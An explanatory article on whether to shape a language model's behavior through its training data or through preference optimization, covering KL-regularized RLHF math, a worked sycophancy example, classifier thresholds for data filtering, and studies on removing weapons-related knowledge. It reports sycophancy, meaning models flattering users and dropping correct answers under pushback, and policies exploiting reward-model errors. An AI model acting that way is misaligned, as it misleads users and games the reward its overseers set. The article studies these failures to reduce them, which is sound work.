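# Applying human preferences to a model's behavior prior or to its final policy

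## What the behavior prior is and where preferences can enter

A language model first learns to imitate text by predicting an enormous amount of it. This gives the model a distribution over the things it might write in any given situation, called its behavior prior. Developers then usually optimize the model by scoring its responses on how much people would like them and training it to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model they deploy is the final policy. Human preferences can enter through the text the model imitates or through the score.

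Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For example, a student asks a multiple-choice question and adds that she thinks the answer is B. The model picks B, though without her remark it would have picked C, the right answer. A developer who wants to prevent this could remove conversations in which an assistant gives in to a mistaken user from the training text, and perhaps add some in which it sticks to the right answer. Or the developer could leave the text alone and, during optimization, give a low score to every answer that gives in. These methods act on the model at different times and take very different amounts of resources, and which one works depends a good deal on where the tendency came from.

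### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the stages well because its developers published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as the first stage and by far the largest. The model goes through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each from those before it. At this stage people choose the training data but don't compare the model's answers. The Olmo team sorted web pages by topic, ranked them by quality with a classifier, and repeated the good ones. In one example they discarded the bottom 40 percent of the pages and used the top 5 percent seven times. They chose the mixture of topics to improve results on tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. A developer could use the same methods with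 pages ranked by how well the people or assistants in them behave.

Midtraining is a shorter run of the same kind on selected documents, totaling 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Developers choose the documents much more deliberately than they do for pretraining. About 6 percent of the Olmo 3 mixture was instruction data and another 8 percent was worked reasoning, most of it synthetic. For the larger Olmo 3 model, midtraining took about a day and a half, compared with some 44 days for pretraining, so a developer has time to try a mixture and revise it based on the result. The Olmo team went through five major rounds.

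Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by imitation, but each example now pairs a prompt with a response that somebody considered good. Judgment enters through whoever writes and selects the responses. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who reused the Olmo 3 data for their own experiments in *Alignment Pretraining*, count 2.15 million conversations in this stage, 150,000 of them about safety. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a weakness of this stage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer for an annotator to write down, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

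Reinforcement learning uses that. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method in its title, RLHF, into three steps. People evaluate the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their evaluations, and training pushes the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. Human judgment enters most directly here, but it comes from particular people following particular instructions, and they disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68 and 72 percent of the time.

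Many developers now replace the second and third steps with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate scoring model. They may then add a round of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each response, for example by testing whether a sum is correct. People contribute to that round by choosing the problems and writing the checks.

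### Policy, reward and distance from the prior

A policy assigns probabilities to responses in a given situation. Every checkpoint defines one, so the behavior prior and the final policy are both policies from different points in training.

A reward is a number that stands for how much people prefer a response, and a reward model is a model that learns to predict it from human judgments. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who is president of South Africa. One response named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person asked preferred the second. The standard assumption is that the probability of such a verdict depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

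P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A's reward is 1 higher than its rival's, A has a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88 percent. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. If annotators choose the flattering answer a little more often than the blunt one, a reward model that fits their choices will give flattery a slightly higher reward. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found some evidence of this tendency in the preference data of three open model families. In all three, the chosen responses scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure taken from the models' internal activations.

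A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will exploit its mistakes. So developers keep a fixed copy of the model from before the optimization, the reference policy, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. In KL-regularized RLHF, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where β sets the price of drift. (The best possible policy under this objective is the prior reweighted by the exponential of reward divided by β.) The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

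KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

In words, it takes responses drawn from P and averages the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. The order matters, and two outcomes are enough to see why. Suppose that when a user is wrong, the prior agrees 90 percent of the time and corrects the user 10 percent of the time, while the new policy does each half the time. Then

KL(policy ‖ prior) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

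KL(prior ‖ policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The gap grows at the extremes. If the policy corrects the user every time, KL(policy ‖ prior) is ln(1/0.1), about 2.3, which a large enough reward can outweigh. KL(prior ‖ policy) is infinite, because the prior sometimes agrees and the policy never does. If instead the prior never corrects anyone, KL(policy ‖ prior) is infinite for any policy that corrects users at all, because corrections lie outside the prior's support, the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. Real language models seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a response that never appears in the samples can never be rewarded, so the effect is much the same.

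RLHF penalizes KL(policy ‖ prior). Ordinary supervised training, as Korbak and colleagues note, minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, KL(data ‖ model). A model trained by imitation is therefore penalized heavily for ruling out anything in its data, so it has to keep some probability on every habit the data contain, good or bad. A policy optimized with RLHF can drop the prior's habits for a finite penalty, but it can't easily acquire behavior that the prior lacks.

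### One stage's output is the next stage's prior

The prior changes over the course of training, because each stage inherits a distribution of behavior from the previous one and alters it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the small model OLMo 2 1B, describes a training recipe in which pretraining is followed by midtraining, SFT, DPO, and two rounds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the final model of the stage before.

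Whether a piece of data belongs to the prior thus depends on which stage of training someone works on. Somebody working on pretraining sees SFT as a late intervention on a model that already has established behaviors, while somebody running RLHF sees the SFT data as part of the prior, since the reference policy is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, according to Liu and colleagues. The second view is the useful one for choosing between methods. Under it, the prior includes everything the model imitated before anyone optimized it for a preference score, so a developer who removes sycophantic answers from the SFT data is working on the prior.

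The stages also overlap. The Olmo 3 midtraining mixture includes an SFT dataset made for an earlier model, Tülu 3. Much of the SFT data in open recipes comes from commercial models that had already been through preference training, which Yang and colleagues raise as a complication for their own results. So the preferences that one company applied to its final policy may well end up in another developer's prior.

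### Where the term comes from

The mathematics comes from a branch of control theory called KL control, in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for departing from a default behavior. In *Sequence Tutor*, an early application to a trained sequence model, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, froze a copy, and treated the copy as a "prior policy". They then trained another network to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen copy, because the rules captured only part of what makes a tune pleasant and the rest had to be learned from the data.

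A few years later, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used a pretrained dialogue model as the prior and rewarded signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. Rewarding a model for pleasing users can also encourage sycophancy. They trained offline, on a fixed batch of recorded conversations. A learner that can't try actions out tends to overrate those it has no data on, and the penalty kept the model near responses that the data covered.

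Robotics researchers had the same problem with recorded data, and the term "behavior prior" comes from their work. In *Keep Doing What Worked*, Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020) learned "behavior modelling priors" from recordings that mixed several tasks, in one version by plain imitation and in another by favoring actions that had gone well. Later that year, in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) gave the shorter term a more general meaning in work on simulated bodies. They used it for a distribution over whole courses of action that is broad enough to contain solutions to many tasks but narrow enough to make finding one manageable.

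Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF in 2022, arguing that the pretrained model is a Bayesian prior and the reward is evidence that updates it. The term has been used loosely since. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses "behavioral prior" for a reference policy that may come from a language model, human knowledge or workflows written into the prompt. Tice and colleagues introduced a narrower term, "alignment prior", for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when asked to act as a particular persona. This prior exists before any post-training, at least one stage earlier than the usual reference policy in RLHF.

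### Which error, and at which stage

For years, researchers mainly suspected preference training of causing sycophancy, which was reasonable because annotators like agreement. But in 2023, Casper and colleagues noted that pretrained models were sycophantic too, and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed. Yang and colleagues have since run three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. On a test of personal advice, Olmo 3 scored 53 percent as a base model, 84 after SFT, 88 after preference training and 87 at the end of training. In all nine pairings of model and test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

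The result shows that preference training, as these developers ran it on small models, left the habit mostly unchanged. A reward might still be able to remove it, since a policy can drop behaviors that its prior contains.

The definition of sycophancy also matters. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two behaviors that share the name. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, like the student's remark about B, which they found in every base model they tested. This deference may emerge very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models deferred to a suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining. The second behavior is giving up a stated answer when the user merely objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when asked only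 "Are you sure?", while the released models abandoned more than half of their weakly held answers.

That seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that their base models gave way in conversation more often than the SFT models did. But the tests differ, because Yang and colleagues pressed the models with escalating arguments and citations rather than a bare objection. Yao and colleagues also found that one base model, Llama 3.1, switched about half of its answers once the user named an alternative.

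Other errors change differently across the same stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the rate of unsafe answers across Olmo 3's training stages. In the branch trained for direct answers, the rate on one benchmark fell from 39 percent in the base model to 3 percent after SFT, rose with DPO, and ended at 3.9 percent. On another benchmark, it ended at 9.8 percent, twice the rate after SFT. A developer worried about unsafe answers in that model would examine the preference stage closely, which is nearly the opposite of the advice for sycophancy.

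Larger models may follow the first pattern more than the second. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of two Gemini models and compared the results with the production models. The two sets were very similar across safety tests, though the researchers warn against extending this finding to other model families.

So a developer has to find out which error the model has, and then at which stage it can be addressed. That stage is not necessarily the one where the error arose. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing the offending examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, even for properties that come from SFT. And a penalty on the final policy can suppress a habit learned in pretraining, provided that the prior already produces the better response often enough for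 training to find it.

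## How the three methods aim at the same distribution

The required frequency depends on the reward and on β, and a short calculation gives the exact relation. The calculation also covers two methods that change the training data instead. Filtering removes examples whose preference score falls below a threshold and trains the model to imitate the rest. Reward-weighted regression keeps every example but weights it in proportion to exp(reward/β). In theory, these two methods and KL-regularized RLHF all multiply the prior probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

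Suppose a student asks a model to check a wrong answer, and the model has only four possible replies. It can correct her, flatter her by saying she is right, ridicule her, or give the excellent reply, which finds the exact step where she went wrong. Under the prior, the model is most likely to flatter her and almost never finds the exact step.

| Reply | Prior | Reward | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.25 | Filtered, reward of at least 1 |
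|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.300 | 1 | 0.568 | 0.821 | 0.997 |
| Flattering but wrong | 0.600 | 0 | 0.418 | 0.030 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.099 | −2 | 0.009 | near 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.149 | 0.003 |

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is

target(y) = prior(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the sum of prior(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. It starts from KL(policy ‖ target), the divergence of any policy from the target. The logarithm of the target is ln prior(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z, so

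KL(policy ‖ target) = KL(policy ‖ prior) − (expected reward)/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ prior) = β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target)

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest only when the policy equals the target. If the model can't match the target, maximizing the objective still minimizes the KL divergence in this direction.

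In the example at β = 1, multiplying the four prior probabilities by e, 1, e⁻² and e² gives 0.815, 0.600, 0.013 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 1.436, gives the probabilities in the table. The objective at this optimum is ln 1.436, or about 0.36, compared with 0.10 for the unchanged prior. A model that always gave the excellent reply would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln(1/0.001), about 6.9, for a total of −4.9. With β this high, a model that flatters the student 42 percent of the time scores higher than a perfect tutor. At β = 0.25, the perfect tutor scores 0.27, which is higher than the prior but lower than the optimum's 0.75.

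Every prompt has its own Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that Z takes a lot of computation to estimate, because it is a sum over everything the model could write. Reinforcement learning doesn't need Z, because it is the same for every policy. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change the target distribution either, because the constant cancels, so only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter.

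### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. They imagine a yes-or-no variable that is true when a response is optimal, and they let its probability be the exponential of the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the highest reward has to be 0, which subtracting a constant from every reward will achieve. Their derivation sets β to 1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) keeps β in, so that

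P(optimal | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a response y given that it is optimal: prior(y) × exp(r(y)/β), divided by the overall probability that a response is optimal. This is the same distribution as the RLHF target.

We can get the same distribution by drawing replies from the prior and keeping each one with probability exp((r(y) − 2)/β). At β = 1, this keeps all of the excellent replies, 37 percent of the correct ones, 14 percent of the flattering ones and 2 percent of the harmful ones. About a fifth of all replies are kept, in the proportions shown in the table. At β = 0.25, only about one in 150 is kept. RLHF tries to train a model to sample from this distribution directly, without discarding most of the replies.

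The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, as Korbak and colleagues note, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Their reading also distinguishes a developer who chooses the wrong target, for example because the reward is wrong, from one who chooses the right target but fails to reach it.

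The equivalence also suggests other ways to reach the target. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use it to steer agents built on models whose weights they can't change. Their method runs several attempts in parallel, estimates how promising each one is, and repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. It beat prompting in three test environments, and with enough computation at the time of use it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats pretraining as another point at which to condition a model on preferences. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) also count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a way of conditioning a pretrained model, although they are unsure how well this describes models after RLHF.

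Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, when the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule replaces it with β ln E[exp(r/β)], which is at least as large as the average reward. A reply equally likely to deserve 0 or 2 has an average reward of 1, but the formula gives 1.43 at β = 1 and 1.83 at β = 0.25. Awkwardly, a developer who followed the Bayesian derivation strictly would thus favor the replies whose quality is least certain.

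### Filtering and weighting as the same update

Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its distribution comes from multiplying the prior by 1 for clean text and by 0 for text that contains a curse, then rescaling. This is equivalent to giving clean text a reward of 0 and cursing a reward of minus infinity, since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, and the result is the same for any β. Filtering at a threshold works the same way. If the threshold keeps only the correct and excellent replies, which together have a prior probability of 0.301, dividing each reply's prior probability by that total gives 0.997 and 0.003.

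Dymetman shows that the filtered distribution is the closest to the prior of all distributions that always pass the filter. Its KL divergence from the prior is the logarithm of 1 over the prior's pass rate, here ln(1/0.301), or about 1.2. RLHF with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing approaches the same distribution as β shrinks towards zero. The β needed for a given pass rate depends on the prior. For a pass rate of 90 percent, Dymetman calculates a β of about 0.23 if the prior passes 10 percent of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. A β copied from another model may therefore give quite different results.

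Filtering keeps every response that clears the threshold, no matter by how much. The excellent reply has a reward of 2 and the correct one a reward of 1, but the correct one is still 300 times as common after filtering, the same ratio as in the prior. Raising the threshold to 2 would fix that but would discard 999 of every 1,000 examples.

Reward-weighted regression preserves differences in reward that filtering discards. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares the two methods' training losses, which both start from the ordinary loss for imitating a response, −ln policy(y). Filtering applies this loss in full to responses whose reward is above the threshold and ignores those below it, whereas reward-weighted regression multiplies each response's loss by exp(r(y)/β).

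In a sample of 1,000 replies that matches the prior's proportions exactly, with β = 1, the 300 correct replies carry a total weight of 815, the 600 flattering ones 600, the 99 harmful ones 13, and the single excellent one 7. These are the proportions of the RLHF optimum, so a model that imitates the weighted data learns that optimum by supervised learning alone. In general, prior(y) × exp(r(y)/β) equals Z × target(y), so maximizing the weighted log-likelihood is equivalent to minimizing KL(target ‖ policy). Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derive the same update in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* for simulated characters learning to move, building on earlier work by Peters and Schaal.

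Other weights fit the scheme too, because any positive weight w has the same effect as a reward of β ln w. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a version that drops examples with negative rewards and weights each remaining example by its reward.

All this assumes that the examples come from the prior. If people or another model wrote them, filtering and weighting produce an improved version of that source instead, but they can't add outputs the source would never produce. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2023) write in *Decoupled Prioritized Resampling for Offline RL* that resampling a dataset is equivalent to imitating a new policy with the same support as the old one.

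### The exchange rate between prior and reward

Dividing the target's probability for response a by its probability for response b makes Z cancel. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, states the resulting ratio, and taking logarithms gives

ln [target(a)/target(b)] = ln [prior(a)/prior(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The log odds after training equal the log odds before it plus the reward difference divided by β. A tenfold increase in the prior odds adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log odds, which has the same effect as increasing the reward difference by 2.3β. If a developer changes the data until the excellent reply is ten times as common relative to its rivals, the effect is the same as raising its reward by 2.3 when β = 1, or by 0.23 when β = 0.1.

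In the example, the correct reply starts half as likely as the flattering one. Its reward is higher by 1, which multiplies that ratio by 2.7 at β = 1, making it 1.4 times as likely, and by 55 at β = 0.25, making it 27 times as likely. The excellent reply's reward is higher than the correct one's by the same amount, but it starts 300 times less likely. It becomes the more likely of the two only if β is below 1/ln 300, about 0.175.

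When the reward takes only two values, the rule applies to all successes as one group and all failures as another. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of success by 7.4. A success rate of 50 percent under the prior rises to 88 percent, but a rate of 0.1 percent rises to only 0.7 percent. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason why rare successes stay rare. Raising the success rate from near 0 to 10 percent adds as much reward as raising it from 90 to 100 percent, but the second is often much easier because the model can already solve the problem.

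They also show how to change the balance. Rewarding at least one success in k attempts gives the same optimum as ordinary RLHF with a separate β for each prompt, set lower where success is rare. Under their formula, with k = 4 and the same starting β of 0.5, the optimal success rate rises to about 14 percent on the hard prompt and drops to 61 percent on the easier one.

When two responses earn the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero and their relative probability depends only on the prior. If one of two equally rewarded correct explanations is 30 times as common as the other before training, it will be 30 times as common afterward, whatever β is. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) identify this as one reason why trained models give such uniform answers. Their remedy uses the exchange rate to raise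 the reward of good but rare responses by just enough to offset the difference in prior probability.

Tiny differences in reward cause the opposite problem when β is very low. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low setting, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies a response's odds over another by about 22,000. Under the standard model of human comparisons, people prefer the response with that lead only 50.25 percent of the time, but the optimal policy picks it over the other almost every time.

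The formula takes the reward as given. *GARDO* notes that if the reward ranks a worse response above a better one, the optimum shifts probability towards the worse one. Filtering and weighting by that reward would have the same effect, so switching between the three methods does not fix a bad reward.

### Where the equivalence breaks

Weighting or filtering whole documents also changes which situations the model learns about. For example, half the conversations in a dataset might involve a mistaken user and the other half ordinary questions, with the assistant replying well in 10 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Keeping only the good replies shrinks the share of conversations with mistaken users from a half to a sixth. Weighting at β = 1, with rewards of 1 for good replies and 0 for bad ones, shrinks it to 39 percent. Within each group, the proportions of good and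 bad replies still match the formula, but the situation in which the model tends to go wrong now makes up less of the training data. RLHF avoids this because its prompts come from a fixed set and each prompt has its own Z.

Peng and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average reward in each situation before computing the weights. In this example, that brings the mistaken users back up to 48 percent. Their experiments on simulated movement showed that this step was crucial.

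The methods also differ when the model can't match the target, because RLHF minimizes KL(policy ‖ target) and supervised learning minimizes KL(target ‖ policy). The difference is most extreme for a filtered target, which gives failing text zero probability. Language models normally give such text some probability, so their KL(policy ‖ filtered target) is infinite. A developer can train a model to imitate filtered data but can't run RLHF with a reward of minus infinity, and has to use a finite penalty and a small β instead.

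Dymetman shows what may happen then, using strings of three symbols that pass if the first and last symbols match. The prior passes about 35 percent of the time. The model in training chooses the last symbol without seeing the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, the RLHF objective led it to put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine valid strings, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on one. The best imitation of the filtered distribution was far more varied, but only 39 percent of its strings passed. Real language models are much less restricted than this one, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

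GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that the target itself is often narrow. Both explanations can be true, and for a pass-or-fail reward a developer can tell them apart by sampling from the prior and discarding the failures. If the trained model's outputs are much less varied than the remaining samples, the target is not the cause.

They also warn that reversing the KL divergence in the penalty won't necessarily add variety. Reversing it changes the target, and the new one may be no broader.

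Finite samples cause trouble mostly for rare responses. With 1,000 replies from the prior, there is a 37 percent chance that the excellent reply never appears, in which case weighting can't raise its probability. If it does appear, it may be given too much weight. For example, if it appears once in a sample of 100, at β = 0.25 its weight is 2,981, against 55 for each correct reply, so the model would learn to give it about 64 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can make training unstable, but a cap also limits how much training can raise the probability of the best responses. RLHF draws new samples as the policy changes, which gives it more chances to find a rare response.

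If a model learns from weighted data, generates new data, and learns from that data weighted the same way, the effect of the weighting compounds. After t rounds, the result is the prior times exp(t × r(y)/β), as if β were t times smaller. Four rounds at β = 1 turn the first RLHF column of the table into the second, and after ten rounds the excellent reply has a probability of about 0.99. This is useful if the reward is right, but a flaw in the reward compounds just as quickly. Repeating a filter with the same threshold, by contrast, changes nothing after the first round.

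Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show that this can happen unintentionally when generators are retrained on the outputs people like best. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, and in the limit the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward. Choosing from fewer candidates slows this down. If an image service offers four pictures and the user picks one, each round can raise the probability of any picture at most fourfold. Mixing in original data at each round keeps the model within a bounded distance of its starting point, and the expected reward still ends up higher than it began.

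RLHF doesn't sharpen the distribution in this way as long as the reference policy stays fixed, because longer training only brings the policy closer to the same target. But if a developer makes each new model the reference for the next run, the reward compounds as it does with repeated weighting.

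## Filtering the training data

The calculations so far have assumed that every example comes with a correct score. Nobody can read a pretraining corpus of trillions of words, so a developer has to train a classifier to score it. The classifier's mistakes determine how much unwanted text stays in the data and how much good text is lost. Filtering with even a very accurate classifier may fail to remove a habit, because a model can learn it from examples that don't visibly show it.

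### Defining and detecting unwanted text

A developer first has to write down what counts as unwanted. For sycophancy, for example, the developer must decide whether an assistant that changes its answer after hearing a good argument is being sycophantic. Rathi and Radford (2026) faced a similar problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while preserving their knowledge of biology, but much text covers both.

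The next step is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Precision and recall measure how well it works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built several classifiers to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. A large model with written instructions did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, but a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

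The ranking changed on real data. When Chen and colleagues filtered a corpus with the small and large models together, the resulting language model had slightly more knowledge of the harmful topics than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small model alone worked. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they tested on, so a good score on synthetic text is weak evidence that a filter will work.

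OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data. The team started with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category to train a classifier, then looked for hard cases in the real data. People labelled images that the classifier had flagged, which exposed its false alarms. To find images it missed, the team took known positives that it tended to get wrong, searched the unlabelled data for similar images, and had people label those too.

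Filtering also has to use little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept it below 1 percent of the training compute by first screening documents with a list of keywords. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and needed no further check, so a classifier only had to read the rest.

### Setting the threshold

The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the score above which documents go. This is where rare targets cause trouble.

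Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are unwanted. A developer has tested a classifier on a sample that was half unwanted and half good. The classifier caught 95 percent of the unwanted documents and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones, so its precision was 95 percent. On the full corpus, it catches 950 of the 1,000 unwanted documents but also flags 5 percent of the 999,000 good ones, which is 49,950. Its precision is below 2 percent, and the developer loses more than 50 good documents for every unwanted one removed.

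Raising the threshold saves good documents and lets more bad ones through. With made-up but plausible figures for two higher thresholds, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Bad documents removed | Bad documents left | Good documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1.9% | 950 | 50 | 49,950 |
| Middle | 80% | 50% | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| High | 50% | 90% | 500 | 500 | 56 |

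To reach the middle row, the classifier can wrongly flag at most about 0.08 percent of good documents. A test on 1,000 good documents would turn up fewer than one such mistake on average, so the developer needs tens of thousands of good documents to estimate the rate with any accuracy.

Filtering is more precise when the target is common. If a fifth of the documents were sycophantic conversations, the classifier from the first row would remove 190,000 of them and only 40,000 good documents, for a precision of 83 percent. But it would leave 10,000 sycophantic conversations in the data, and a model can learn a lot from that many.

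OpenAI set a low threshold for removing images from DALL·E 2's training data. Its filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's policy. The team reasoned that it could teach a model something new later with more data, but that making it forget something would be much harder.

Losing 5 percent of a corpus often does little harm, since a developer may have other text to replace it. But the losses are uneven, because the good documents that a filter removes are the ones that most resemble the bad ones. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

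The harm from missed documents is harder to predict. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels before training. When the labels were already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold and training a larger model, which learned the wanted subjects from the remaining text. The model still performed somewhat worse on everything else.

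### Removing the text and retraining

Deleting documents shrinks the dataset, and a model trained on less data may be worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining data to reach the same number of tokens.

A filter can also act on parts of a document, so a mostly harmless article with one medical paragraph can stay in the data without that paragraph. Rathi and Radford classified individual tokens and tried two ways of handling the medical ones. In one, the model still read these tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each token with a placeholder so that the model never saw it. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering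 whole documents did, with less damage to the models' ability in biology.

The developer then trains two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tests both on what the filter was meant to remove and on everything it should have left intact. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, the developer can't tell whether a low score comes from the filter or from a weak model.

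The tests need checking too. O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model with no knowledge of the subject could therefore appear to have kept some. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

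### Evidence on dangerous knowledge

Chen and colleagues' filter reduced the model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. Since guessing gets 25 percent, they describe this as removing a third of the model's advantage over chance. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so a third is only 2.9 points. The experiment shows that filtering can be selective, but not how well it would work on a model that would otherwise learn a lot of dangerous information.

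*Deep Ignorance* provides stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two keywords, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of the midtraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier in midtraining and removed 5 percent of the documents at that stage. When the biological-threat test didn't show the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not clearly reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

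The filter also lasted much longer than safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful topics. Circuit breaking worked about as well at first, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. The filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge after this fine-tuning. They also withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards.

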